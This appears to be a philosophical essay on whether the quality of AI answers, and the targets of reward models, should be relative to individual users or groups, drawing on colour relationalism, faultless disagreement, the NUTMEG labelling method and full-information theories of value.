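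Allen thinks that contextualism fits words like "fun" and "tasty" better than it fits color words. People readily say that something is fun for them, but they say that a white wall *looks* orange to them, not that it *is* orange to them. "Good for Ana" is ordinary English too, but it usually means that something benefits Ana, as vegetables do even if she dislikes them. The per-user target uses the phrase for whatever Ana favors, so ordinary speech supports it less than it might seem to.

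One contextualist reply is that people in a conversation share a standard, or try to establish one, and that "good" refers to that standard, so Ana and Ben do contradict each other. MacFarlane objects that people also disagree across conversations. At ten he thought that fish sticks were delicious, and he now disagrees with his younger self. Two research groups that have never heard of each other can disagree about whether an epidemic probably came from birds. This objection is especially damaging for ratings, because raters who score answers separately don't talk to each other, so their scores can't be about a standard established in conversation.

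*Indexical Contextualism and the Challenges from Disagreement* considers three replies available to a contextualist about words like "beautiful". The contextualist can redefine disagreement, claim that speakers fail to notice the index in their own words, or claim that speakers presuppose a common taste. The paper argues that none of these replies is both plausible and able to explain all the evidence. *Disagreeing in context* (Marques, 2015), however, defends contextualism about taste and value and separately explains why disagreement seems to persist. One possible explanation is that people with compatible beliefs can still want incompatible things. Ana may want to send the answer to a client while Ben wants to rewrite it first.

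A developer could reply that a per-user target only stipulates what a score measures and doesn't interpret anybody's words. Cohen himself has moved in this direction, since according to Byrne and Hilbert he now presents his contextualism about color words as a proposal for revising how those words connect to the world. The developer's reply deals with the point about language. But if Ana and Ben were disagreeing about something besides what each favors, their two scores still leave it out.

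### Faultless disagreement

Relativists about truth, who keep a single property and let the truth of a judgment vary between people, claim that they can preserve the disagreement without saying that either side is mistaken. Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* gives the standard definition: a disagreement is faultless if one person believes p, another believes not-p, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the two painters' work well and have thought about it enough.

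Kölbel then gives a short proof that this is impossible:

1. Olivia believes p, and Felicity believes not-p.
2. If p, then what Felicity believes is not true, so she has made a mistake.
3. If not-p, then what Olivia believes is not true, so she has made a mistake.
4. Either p or not-p, so one of them has made a mistake.

Apart from ordinary logic, the proof assumes only that p is true exactly when p, and that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true. Crispin Wright reports that most theorists, except relativists and himself, have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent.

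Contextualists can accept the proof, because on their view Olivia and Felicity have different propositions in mind and don't really disagree. Relativists reject one of its assumptions. They hold that the same proposition can be true for Olivia and false for Felicity, so believing it is a mistake only for someone for whom it is false. Kölbel favors this kind of relativism, but he doesn't claim that every dispute about taste is faultless. For example, someone who has forgotten what an actress looked like may misjudge how pretty she was.

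But two people don't necessarily disagree when one accepts what the other rejects. MacFarlane's example is the proposition that Joe is sitting, which can be true at one time and false at another. If you accept it at two o'clock and I reject it at three, we don't disagree, because Joe may have stood up. The relativist has to show that Ana and Ben aren't talking past each other in the same way. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, considers a version of the view on which each speaker's own standards of taste determine whether that speaker's assertion is true. On this version, two speakers who contradict each other, Tim and Paul, both speak truly. MacFarlane doesn't regard this as proper relativism.

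In MacFarlane's own version, accuracy depends on the standards of whoever is assessing the assertion. He explains this in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, a comment on their book. By Ana's standards, her judgment is accurate and Ben's is not, while by Ben's standards the reverse is true. Both can agree that if one judgment is accurate, the other isn't. You and I could not say this about Joe, since we might both have been accurate.

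Andy Egan has a related proposal. In *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, Egan (2021) describes the idea behind all such views as the thought that each of us is largely right although we think very different things. On his account of color, as Cohen explains it, calling a chip unique green expresses something that is true of a person at a time if the chip would look unique green to that person then. The claims that the chip is unique green and that it is bluish green can't both be true of the same person at the same time, but each can be true of a different person. In *Disputing about Taste*, Egan (2010) applies this approach to arguments about taste. When Ana calls an answer good, she is in effect inviting Ben to find that it suits him too. This makes sense as long as they assume they are alike in the relevant respect. If they discover they aren't, there is little point in arguing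 further.

The disagreement that relativists preserve is probably of little use to a reward model. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that faultless disagreement never rationally requires either person to revise a belief, whereas ordinary disagreement sometimes does. If a colleague adds up the same column of figures and gets a different total, I should check my own. Under relativism, Ana can say that she disagrees with Ben and that his judgment is inaccurate by her standards, but this gives her no reason to change her rating. The same is true for Ben. The developer would therefore train the same r_u on the same comparisons whether contextualism or relativism is correct.

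### Answer length and a broken proof

In some cases nothing is lost when the disagreement disappears. Kölbel observes that people who disagree about how many people are in a room assume that somebody has made an error and that it is worth looking again, but people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't. Disagreements about how long an answer should be are mostly like the one about sardines. Suppose Ana wants three sentences on how to reset a router and Ben wants a page that explains every step. Once each knows what the other prefers, there is nothing more to investigate. Ben may have said that the short answer was too short, but he would probably be satisfied with "too short for me". If the short answer left out a warning that a reset erases the settings, Ben would have a further complaint, but about the missing warning rather than the length.

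Whether a proof works does not depend on the user. Suppose an answer claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward, and offers as proof that the first forty values are all prime, which they are. Ana finds the proof convincing, and Ben says that it doesn't work. Ben is right, because at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The proof "works for Ana" only in the sense that it convinced her. If a developer gives it a high score for Ana and a low one for Ben, the scores are consistent, but neither shows that the proof is invalid.

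*Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) gives an even simpler case. Two diners agree to leave a 12 percent tip but calculate different amounts, so at least one of them has miscalculated or used a faulty phone. Nobody would conclude that each amount is correct for the diner who calculated it. Ana would probably view her verdict on the proof the same way. Once she saw the factorization of 1,681, she would take back her verdict rather than insist that the proof had been good for her until then. If she later came to prefer longer answers, she would have no similar reason to take back her earlier preference for short ones.

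Many ratings combine both kinds of judgment. Ana may have liked the proof partly because she found it easy to follow, which can reasonably vary between readers. A per-user target does no harm there if the developer separately checks whether the proof is valid.

Disputes over tone fall somewhere between disputes over length and disputes over whether a proof is valid. According to *Disputing Taste*, people in aesthetic disputes often offer and withdraw reasons at length, and on one view these disputes serve to align people with peers who share their preferences. Two people who argue over how their office should write condolence letters may agree on a common practice. If each gets drafts that suit their own taste, they may never have the argument. That is a loss, though a smaller one than accepting an invalid proof. A pooled target built from the same comparisons wouldn't prevent it, because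 the comparisons record which draft someone chose but not why.

### One user at one moment

Even where indexing does no harm, it isn't obvious that the index should be a user. Byrne and Hilbert show that a relationalist about color who relies on the argument from variation can't stop at indexing colors to people. A chip can look different to Norm as his eyes adapt to the light, so "green for Norm" is too crude. The relationalist has to replace Norm with a long list of facts about the current state of his visual system, and specify the viewing conditions in the same detail. Byrne and Hilbert object that the resulting fine-grained colors hardly ever recur. If someone swaps a banana for an orange in a bowl, every other piece of fruit gets a new fine-grained color, even if it looks the same as before. The same happens if the observer looks at a white wall for a few seconds and then looks back.

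Colors that don't recur are no use as guides. A shopper can learn that the tasty tomatoes are the slightly yellowish-green ones with well-developed stripes, because that color turns up on one tomato after another. Its fine-grained versions would recur only if the shopper viewed each tomato against a standard background under a calibrated lamp. Byrne and Hilbert add that fine-grained colors remove agreement as well as disagreement. Norm and Norma both say that the chip is green, but if each means green for an observer in their own exact state, they have said different things.

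The same argument applies to variation within a single user. Ana may reliably prefer short answers on her phone and long ones at her desk, or blunt comments on her code and gentle ones on her poems. These differences are orderly, not noise. If orderly variation between Ana and Ben is a reason to give them separate standards, orderly variation within Ana should be a reason to give her several. Quality would then be indexed to something like Ana on her phone, on a Thursday evening, after three earlier replies. A per-user target instead averages over Ana's situations, much as a pooled target averages over people, and variation alone is not a reason to accept only one of these averages.

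The reason for stopping at individual users is practical. The typical user in the Community Alignment sample that Eldagla and colleagues studied had made 225 usable comparisons. Dividing these among two devices, ten topics and three moods gives 60 combinations, with fewer than four comparisons each on average. With a few more distinctions, most combinations would have none, and the user's next question would usually come from a combination for which the reward model had no training data.

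A developer can get around this by sharing information between combinations. The model might learn that nearly everyone prefers shorter answers on a phone, and score long answers lower whenever Ana is using hers. This is sensible, but it depends on regularities that hold across many people and occasions. In their tomato example, Byrne and Hilbert similarly argue that a relationalist may be able to explain what the shopper does, but only by using much coarser categories than the fine-grained colors. A model can likewise learn what is good for Ana from Ben's choices only to the extent that Ana and Ben are alike.

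### One hundred raters in two groups

Quality could instead be indexed to something coarser than a single user, such as a group of users. In an invented example, 100 raters choose between two answers. Group A has 60 members, of whom 54 prefer answer 1. Group B has 40 members, of whom 10 prefer answer 1. Altogether, 64 raters prefer answer 1 and 36 prefer answer 2. In this example, each target follows the majority of the people it covers.

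| Target | Answer for group A | Answer for group B | Raters it overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1 | 1 | 6 + 30 = 36 |
| One per group | 1 | 2 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| One per individual | each rater's own choice | each rater's own choice | 0 |

Group targets overrule 20 fewer people than the pooled target. Thirty members of B get the answer they prefer, which they didn't get under the pooled target, but ten others lose theirs and would have kept it if the developer hadn't put them in B. The six dissenters in A don't get the answer they prefer under either approach.

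Under majority rule, dividing people into groups can never increase the total number overruled. A group that chooses answer 1, as the pooled target did, still overrules its members who prefer answer 2. In a group that chooses answer 2, at least as many members prefer 2 as prefer 1, so no more of them are overruled than before. Even if a developer divided the 100 raters at random into twenty groups of five, the number overruled would fall from 36 to about 29 on average. The falling totals therefore don't show that the groups have standards of their own. Individual targets reach zero automatically, because each is based on only one person's preference.

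The meaning of *good for group B* is also unclear when B is divided. Cohen runs into the same difficulty with color. To make room for ordinary disagreement, he suggests that color words usually attribute coarse-grained colors, relative to the kinds of perceivers and circumstances that matter in the conversation, which are usually normal perceivers in normal conditions. Byrne and Hilbert apply this to the chip. When Norm calls it unique green, he means that it is unique green for a normal perceiver. But normal perceivers disagree about where unique green lies, so no chip has that color for normal perceivers in general. Norm is therefore wrong, and Norma is wrong for the same reason, although relationalism was supposed to show how both could be right. In *Redder and Realer*, Cohen calls such pairs a hard case. It is unclear whose vision sets the standard when both are normal, and he leaves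 open several options, only some of which count the pair as disagreeing.

Thirty of group B's forty members prefer answer 2, and the other ten prefer answer 1. If an answer is good for B only when its members generally favor it, with no sizable minority against, then neither answer is good for B, and all forty are wrong to think that the one they prefer is. If a majority is enough, only the ten are wrong. But Cohen rejected letting majorities determine color, because a change in the population could then change a thing's color without changing the thing. The same objection applies to groups. If twenty-one of the thirty left B, answer 1 would become the better answer for the group by ten to nine.

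### NUTMEG and dissent within a group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical method based on this kind of index. Researchers can use it to clean up human labels before they train a reward model. The method assumes that each item has one true label per subpopulation, whereas older methods such as MACE assume one true label for everyone and treat departures from it as errors. In NUTMEG's model, rater j tries on a given item with probability θ_j, and a rater who tries always gives the true label of their own group. Otherwise the rater picks a label at random, with probabilities specific to that rater. Ivey and colleagues call this spam, although they note that the term covers any departure from the correct label, hostile or not. The method estimates each group's true labels and each rater's θ_j from the recorded labels.

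Suppose we apply this model to group B and know that every member tries 80 percent of the time and otherwise flips a coin. Each member then gives the group's true label with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the other label with probability 0.1. If both labels were equally likely to begin with, a vote of 30 to 10 for answer 2 makes the odds that it is the group's true label (0.9/0.1)^(30−10) = 9^20 to 1, or roughly 12 billion billion to one. Since a rater who tries always gives the group's label in this model, it also treats all ten dissenters as having spammed on this item. It cannot represent their disagreement, a quarter of the group's votes, as a difference in standards. NUTMEG can therefore wrongly treat disagreement within a group as error, as MACE can with disagreement between groups.

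Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated raters, about 80 percent in a majority group and the rest in a minority group, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the two groups' true labels differed on more items, the older methods recovered fewer of the minority's true labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them for both groups. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But the simulated raters fit NUTMEG's central assumption perfectly, since those who weren't spamming always agreed with their group. The test therefore shows that NUTMEG can separate two groups when each is unanimous, but gives no evidence that real groups are unanimous.

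Small groups also need far more data. When the minority made up 30 percent of the raters, five labels per item were enough for 92 percent accuracy on its true labels. When it made up 10 percent, the method would have needed more than fifteen. Much of this difference arises because many items get no label from a small minority. If 15 of the 150 raters belong to the minority and five raters are assigned to each item at random, about 59 percent of the items get no minority label. So a developer who divides people into smaller groups to reduce disagreement within them will soon have the same shortage of data as with a single user.

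Ivey and colleagues then used POPQUORN, a dataset in which people of known gender, age, race and education rated texts for politeness and offensiveness. They trained classifiers to predict how each group would label a text and tested them on raters left out of training. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted the groups' judgments better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues take this to mean that the groups didn't vary systematically, although they found the examples highly subjective when they read them. Some people may find an encouraging remark offensive because it contains vulgar language, and others may excuse an unkind one as sarcasm. People can therefore really differ in ways that these group labels don't capture. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that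 most real data vary in ways that subpopulations don't fully explain.

### When users have to share an answer

An individual target overrules nobody only if everyone can have their own answer. If a city council wants to publish one of the two answers on its website, and its readers are the 100 raters in the example, their individual scores don't determine which answer to publish. A majority vote would choose answer 1 and overrule 36 readers, just as the pooled target did.

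The council could add up the readers' scores instead of counting votes. Suppose each of the 64 readers who prefer answer 1 scores it 0.5 points higher than answer 2, and each of the other 36 scores answer 2 higher by 1.2 points. The first group gives answer 1 a lead of 64 × 0.5 = 32 points, but the second gives answer 2 a lead of 36 × 1.2 = 43.2, so answer 2 wins. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, though, a gap of 1.2 means only that a reader would choose answer 2 about 77 percent of the time. The 36 readers may feel more strongly, or they may just choose more consistently. Somebody has to decide whether their larger gap should give them more influence, and the claim that quality is relative to users doesn't help with that decision. Ana and Ben can agree about which answer is better for each of them and still want the council to publish different ones.

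A private answer can also affect people who never rate it. Suppose a user asks for a notice about noise at night to put up in the hallway, and prefers the draft that names the family upstairs. Her per-user target gives that draft the higher score, and the family doesn't score it. The developer could add an index for the family and record that the notice is good for her and bad for them. Both statements would be true, but they wouldn't settle whether the system should write the notice. This conflict doesn't depend on any disagreement about the notice, because the user may know that it will humiliate her neighbors.

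Group targets add a conflict over how to draw the groups. Ivey and colleagues ran NUTMEG separately for gender, age, race and education, so a single rater belongs to four groups, which may have different true labels for the same text. They also mention grouping raters by how they rate, but didn't test it. This should reduce dissent within groups by putting people who rate alike together. But the groups then fit the ratings partly by construction, and if a developer keeps dividing them until no dissent is left, the result hardly differs from individual targets.

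Suppose instead that the developer divides the 100 raters by age into two groups of fifty, and that 32 people in each group prefer answer 1. Both groups' targets are then answer 1, and they overrule the same 36 people as the pooled target. Under the earlier division, B's target was answer 2, so the ten members of B who prefer answer 1 counted as mistaken. Under the division by age, the thirty members of B who prefer answer 2 count as mistaken instead, although nobody has changed a rating.

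## How a user can still be wrong about the quality of an answer

If an answer is good for a user whenever the user favors it, then a user who favors an answer can't be wrong about whether it is good for them. Ben or a reward model can be wrong about what is good for Ana, but Ana can't. This result is awkward because people often change their minds about an answer and say they misjudged it.

Color relationalists face the same complaint. If a tomato is red for anyone to whom it looks red, it is hard to see how anyone could misperceive its color. In *A Relationalist's Guide to Error About Color Perception*, Cohen would give up relationalism if he couldn't answer this complaint, because people correct their own and each other's color reports, and because he thinks vision can represent the world only if it can also misrepresent it. If his answer works for color, a developer might use it to justify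 correcting users under a per-user target.

### Sally's tomato and the rented Chevrolet

Some errors are easy for a relationalist to recognize because they have little to do with color. A drunk who sees a pink elephant is wrong because there is no elephant, whatever pinkness turns out to be. Cohen also imagines a ripe tomato that makes itself look green by acting telekinetically on the visual cortex, bypassing the eye. He is inclined to call this an error too, since seeing something as green implies that the experience came about in roughly the usual way. Similar errors occur in ratings. A user may praise an answer for a warning it doesn't contain, or click on the wrong answer by accident. A developer can discard such ratings without a theory of quality, but this doesn't help with a user who reads an answer carefully and likes it but is mistaken about its quality.

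Cohen explains ordinary errors about color by distinguishing two layers of representation. In his main example, Sally looks at a tomato in a laboratory. On the first layer, she represents it as having a fine-grained color, red for her in her present circumstances. On the second, she represents it as simply red, which Cohen treats as a coarse-grained color, meaning red for people much like her in circumstances much like those she normally encounters. The experimenter has arranged the viewing conditions so that the tomato looks quite different from how it would look to her outside, and Sally can't see that anything is unusual. (Cohen calls the tomato ripe, but as Pendaran Roberts notes in *Color relationalism, ordinary illusion, and color incompatibility*, the example only works if it is unripe.) The tomato is red for Sally in the laboratory, so she would have been right if she had claimed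 only that. Her mistake is to conclude that it is simply red. The experimenter could also have caused this mistake by drugging her instead of changing the lighting.

Cohen once made the same mistake in a parking lot. He had parked a red rented Chevrolet in daylight and came back for it at night, when it looked gray under the lot's sodium vapor lamps. Cohen didn't realize this, so he kept walking past it, looking for a red car. The car was gray for him in that light, but not in the sense in which it had been red that afternoon.

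The second layer is vague, and Cohen thinks it should be. Viewing something from a meter away in even light is clearly ordinary and viewing it three miles under water clearly isn't, while candlelight is somewhere in between. He also accepts that Sally's error comes from her assumptions about herself and the room, and that her visual system is at fault only in the way a witness is when their testimony is true but misleading. If someone told her about the trick, she could drop the assumptions, though the tomato would presumably still look red.

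### Whether the second layer undermines the argument from variation

Roberts concludes that Cohen's treatment of error defeats the argument from variation, which depends on the claim that nothing makes one of two conflicting color appearances correct rather than the other. Coarse-grained colors seem to provide a way to decide between them. If Sally represents the unripe tomato as coarse-grained red and somebody outside the laboratory represents it as coarse-grained green, the other person is right, because the tomato looks green to normal observers in normal conditions. Such conflicts can also occur outside laboratories, because on Cohen's account people represent coarse-grained colors whenever they tacitly assume that they and their surroundings are normal, which is most of the time.

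How much this damages Cohen's argument depends on whether people see coarse-grained colors or only think and talk about them. If people see them, Cohen's premise is false. Cohen seems to prefer the second option. His *Redness, Reality, and Relationalism*, a reply to two other critics, holds that nearly all fine-grained perceptions are correct and attributes most ordinary errors to coarse-grained thought and language. Roberts agrees that this avoids an outright contradiction but thinks it leaves a serious tension. Cohen finds it hard to imagine what could make one perception right and another wrong. Yet he has said that one thought about color can be right and another wrong, because the tomato has the property that the first attributes to it and lacks the property that the second does. Anyone who can imagine this for thoughts can also imagine it for perceptions, and can imagine that the property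 isn't relational at all.

Cohen could answer that the coarse-grained standard gives no reason to prefer one appearance to another. By that standard, Sally's mistake is to infer the tomato's color from how it looks to her now. If she and someone outside each report only how it looks from where they stand, they are both right. The standard gives no reason to side with Norm or Norma either. It also depends on people's interests. Someone who starts to think about bees can say that a tomato is red for us but not for a bee, and the usual standard no longer applies. Byrne and Hilbert need a fact about the chip that would make Norm right regardless of anyone's interests, and a standard that people set for their own purposes isn't such a fact.

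This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it weakens the standard. If daylight is the standard only because people usually care how things look in daylight, then Sally's error shows that she claimed more than she was entitled to, not that daylight is a better light for seeing tomatoes.

Roberts also objects that people don't normally distinguish a coarse-grained kind of red from a fine-grained one. A similar distinction is less strange for the quality of AI answers, because people readily say that something was good enough for the moment but wasn't really any good.

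### An invalid argument in a student's essay

Suppose a student is writing an essay against her school's new timetable. Her main argument is that if the timetable were harming students, their grades would have fallen, and they have fallen, so the timetable is harming students. Around midnight she asks an AI system for comments and gets two answers. She prefers the first, which calls the argument convincing and tidies the wording. The second explains that the conclusion doesn't follow, since harder exams might have lowered grades, and suggests comparing her school with one that kept its old timetable.

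Her argument is invalid no matter who reads it. An argument of the same form would prove that Rome is in Spain: if Rome were in Spain, it would be in Europe; Rome is in Europe; so Rome is in Spain. At least one claim in the first answer can therefore be judged independently of her preference. But tonight she prefers the answer with the false claim, so a per-user target scores that answer higher.

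Cohen's two layers plausibly describe her error in the essay example. The first answer is good for her now, but it is not good in the broader sense if people like her would prefer the second answer once they were rested and understood what was wrong with the argument. She is right if she thinks only that the first answer suits her tonight, but she makes Sally's mistake if she thinks it is good feedback. She may have no more warning than Sally did, because the flaw she has missed doesn't look like a flaw to her.

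But this changes Cohen's account in one respect. His second layer refers to the circumstances a person *normally* encounters. The student may write all her essays tired and at midnight, and most people like her may never have studied what makes an argument valid. In that case the first answer could be good for people like her in ordinary conditions, and she would have made no mistake at all. Being rested and informed is a better condition for judging an essay, which doesn't mean it is the usual one. Cohen can define normal conditions by what people are used to, but a developer who wants to correct the student has to say what makes some conditions better. (The developer also has to decide who counts as a person like her, which raises the problem of choosing a group again.)

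A user's ratings alone don't show when she judges answers best. Suppose that on twenty evenings she chooses between an answer that praises a faulty argument and one that corrects it, and picks the praise 15 times. On twenty mornings, after rereading her work, she faces similar choices and picks the praise 4 times. A reward model fitted to the evening choices scores the praise log(15/5) = 1.10 points above the correction. A model fitted to the morning choices scores it 1.39 points below, since log(4/16) = −1.39. A model fitted to all forty choices, 19 of which went to praise, scores it only 0.10 points below. Each model accurately describes the choices it was fitted to. To train on the morning choices alone, the developer needs a reason to think that she judges better then.

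The student can also be wrong about her own reactions. Cohen discusses a well-known picture of a checkerboard with a shadow across it, in which two identical patches look very different. He suggests that the viewer's visual system in effect predicts, falsely, that the patches would still look different if both were seen in the same conditions. The student may likewise be assuming that she will still be happy with the first answer tomorrow. If she won't be, a per-user model could in principle detect the mistake from her later ratings. But this is a mistake about what she will favor, and it leaves open whether tomorrow's judgment is better than tonight's.

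### Why an error is not yet a reason to defer

People can fall short of a standard they have no reason to care about. In his reply to critics, Cohen discusses a sign on the car deck of a ferry that forbids cars to move while the ferry is in motion. Drivers easily understand that their cars must stay still relative to the deck while the ferry moves relative to the water. A driver who says that her car isn't moving is wrong by the standard of the shore, since it may be crossing the bay at fifteen knots, but she has no reason to take back what she said.

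The parking lot case seems different only because Cohen wanted to find his car, which gave him a reason to defer to the daylight standard. He remembered the car by its daylight color, so it mattered to him that the car would not be gray in daylight. If he had come to photograph the lot at night, he would have needed to know about the gray instead.

The student can therefore accept that rested and informed people like her would prefer the second answer, and still reply that she is tired and prefers the first. On Cohen's account, a system is entitled to tell her, if it is true, that she would probably judge differently under other conditions, but it has no grounds for treating that other judgment as the one that counts.

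### Causing approval and meriting it

In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), John McDowell compares values to colors but points out that a thing is red if it is disposed to cause certain experiences, whereas a valuable thing must also merit the response it gets. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, reads McDowell as holding that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents. We don't ask whether a tomato merits being seen as red, but when someone is frightened, we can ask whether there was anything to be afraid of. If there wasn't, the person has a reason to calm down.

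The student's approval is more like fear than like seeing red. She approves of the first answer partly because she thinks it has assessed her argument correctly. It hasn't, so to that extent the answer doesn't merit her approval, even if everyone in her class likes it too. She also has some reason to give up an unmerited response, so McDowell's idea supplies what Cohen's account lacked. This counts against the argument from color to per-user targets because, if McDowell is right, favoring an answer is never enough to make it good, even though looking green to someone can be enough to make a chip green for that person.

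On this view, a system could have authority to contradict a user even if every other user agreed with her. But it would first have to show that her response to the answer was unmerited, and the idea of merit doesn't explain how. For the argument in the essay, the rules of logic show whether the response is merited. But the plain and warm drafts of the condolence letter may both merit approval, in which case the system has no grounds for contradicting anyone.

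It is also unclear what merit is. McDowell was replying to John Mackie, who argued that objective values would be too strange to exist. In *Values vs. secondary qualities*, López de Sa (2006) finds two interpretations of the reply, one that vindicates realism about values but doesn't answer Mackie, and one that answers Mackie but puts the realism in doubt. A developer faces a similar choice. If merit is a fact about the answer regardless of how people respond to it, the comparison with color isn't needed. If merit depends on how suitable people would respond, the developer has to say which people are suitable and why the student should listen to them.

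Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, models his standard for judging beauty on color. We call the color an object appears to have in daylight, to a healthy eye, its true color, and we wouldn't accept a jaundiced man's verdict on colors. For beauty, the equivalent of the healthy eye is a critic with good sense, delicate taste and practice, who has compared many works and is free of prejudice. The joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste.

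To explain delicacy, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste a barrel of wine that is supposed to be excellent. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other complains of a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that the two men's palates would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the barrel, though it would have been harder to convince the bystanders.

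A practiced reader notices the gap in the student's argument much as Sancho's relatives tasted leather in the wine. The example about Rome confirms the gap, as the key at the bottom of the barrel confirmed their judgment. Hume's account would give a system authority to the extent that it has the qualities of a good critic. Hume treats having these qualities as a question of fact, so a developer would need evidence other than the system's confident tone, such as tests of how reliably it finds invalid steps and whether it favors one side of a political question.

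Hume also calls some preferences innocent and says that no standard can decide between them. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person may like a concise style while another likes a rich one. So Hume's critics could overrule the student about her argument but not about how long the comments on it should be. Their skill is also in judging works, and a good judge of essays may have little idea which comments would help a tired student with hers.

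### What the student would want if she knew more

Other accounts appeal to what people would want under better conditions. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis proposes, roughly, that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He recognizes that this depends on which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Lewis is usually read as taking ideal conditions to be full imaginative acquaintance, so the student should vividly imagine handing in each version of the essay and reading her teacher's comments. If "we" means people like her, this is close to Cohen's second layer with "ideal" in place of "normal". If "we" means only the student, the standard is per-user, but she can still be wrong. A system that used this last standard could contradict her if she hadn't properly imagined the options, but not on the grounds that other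 people who had imagined them fully would choose differently.

Peter Railton applies a similar idea to what is good for one person. In the version that Loeb (1995) quotes, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and without errors in reasoning. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) uses a passage from an earlier statement of the view to show why the wording matters. In it, Railton imagines that an actual person, A, turns into a fully informed version, A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want in A's actual situation, rather than what A+ wants for A+.

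The essay example shows why a fully informed version of the student has to choose on behalf of the actual student, not for herself. She would already know that her argument was invalid, so an answer that pointed this out would be worthless to her. But if she is choosing for the tired student at midnight, she will probably want that student to read it. She might choose otherwise if the essay were due in ten minutes, because there would be no time to repair the argument and the other answer's tidier wording might at least help.

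On Railton's account, an answer's quality is relative to the user, but her present reaction does not determine it. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, explains that the account takes non-moral values to be constituted by natural facts, which are independent of subjective opinions. An answer can therefore be good for a user whether or not she likes it.

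Richard Brandt's account is stricter about reasoning. He counts a desire as rational if it would survive what he calls "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic." A wish to hear that an invalid argument is convincing seems unlikely to survive. According to *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988), Brandt believes that finding out what is good in this sense settles what to desire and what to choose. For example, he would advise a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles to ask whether he would prefer the new post after this correction.

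### Whether an informed self has any authority

If a user's favor is what makes an answer good, there seems to be no reason to put the user in a better position to judge before asking. David Enoch makes this objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005) with the example of a watch. We check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no point in checking the battery. Likewise, a developer who corrects for the student's tiredness seems to be treating her favor as evidence of quality, after having said that quality consists in her favor.

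Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with a different example, a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the person cleanse their palate between flavors, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They want the person's liking to be a response to what the ice cream is really like, and aren't steering the person toward an answer they already know. According to Sobel, information has the same role in accounts of a person's good, since it gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing between. He mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants a happy marriage to him, which she can't have.

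Sobel's reply fits the essay well. The student thinks she is choosing an answer based on a check that found her argument sound, and there is no such answer. A developer can correct for this mistake and still hold that her preferences make answers good for her. The reply justifies correcting for false beliefs about an answer, and for tiredness if it keeps her from taking the answer in. It doesn't justify making her more patient or fonder of logic, because that would change what she likes rather than show her what she is getting. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't work against someone who openly proposes a revised notion of value, and a developer choosing a quality target could say they are doing that.

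One of the other objections to *full* information comes from Sobel himself, who doubted in an earlier article (1994) that anyone could acquire it. To compare all the lives open to her, a person would have to know what each was like from the inside. But some lives are the way they are because the people who lead them have never known anything else, so she wouldn't experience such a life as they do if she came to it after many others. If she forgot each life before starting the next, it is unclear how she would compare them at the end.

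Connie Rosati (1995), whose targets include Railton's definition, argues that what a person can vividly appreciate depends on her temperament and abilities, so there may be no single point of view from which anyone could appreciate every life she might lead. If acquiring all this information turned the student into a very different person, it would also be doubtful whether that person could speak for her. A version of the student who had come to love formal logic might want her to give up the essay and spend the night on proofs. Railton can reply that this adviser has to consider the actual student's situation, but the student may still wonder why she should trust someone so unlike her.

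These objections are much stronger against a theory of what makes a whole life good than against a correction to one essay. To choose well between the two answers, the student needs to know that her conclusion doesn't follow. She can learn this without knowing what it is like to be a monk or a surgeon, and learning it would hardly turn her into someone else.

Even if Railton is right to give authority to the informed student, an AI system can only estimate what she would want. Sobel notes a common complaint that nobody could know much about the wants of a highly idealized person. The system can contradict the actual student with some confidence when its estimate depends on something it can check, such as whether an argument is valid. Railton's account gives it almost no authority to do so when it is guessing that she would come to like warmer condolence letters if she were wiser.

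### Correction by the user's own aims

Even while tired, the student presumably wants her argument to support her conclusion. If so, the second answer serves an aim she already has, and the system doesn't need to appeal to people like her or to a better-informed version of her. Hume describes this kind of correction. A bad critic can always insist on his own feeling, but if we show him a principle he accepts in other cases, and then show him that it applies to this one, he has to conclude that the fault is his. The student will agree that the argument about Rome proves nothing. Once she sees that her own argument has the same form, she has a reason to change her mind that the driver on the ferry never had, because she was already trying to meet the standard her argument fails.

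This makes the user's aims a better basis for correction than any of the broader standards, but it also changes the target. Quality is still relative to the user, but an answer is now good for the student to the extent that it serves her aims, and her preference for it is at best evidence that it does. A reward model trained only on comparisons would have trouble learning this target, since the comparisons don't record her aims.

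A system can appeal to a user's aims to correct her judgment of an answer only when the answer's flaw works against those aims. If she is writing a parody of bad reasoning, an invalid step may be just what she needs. If she wants to win a debate in front of judges who won't notice the flaw, the system can still tell her that the argument is invalid, but it can't claim that the flaw defeats her purpose. There may be other objections to helping her mislead the judges, but they aren't based on what is good for her.

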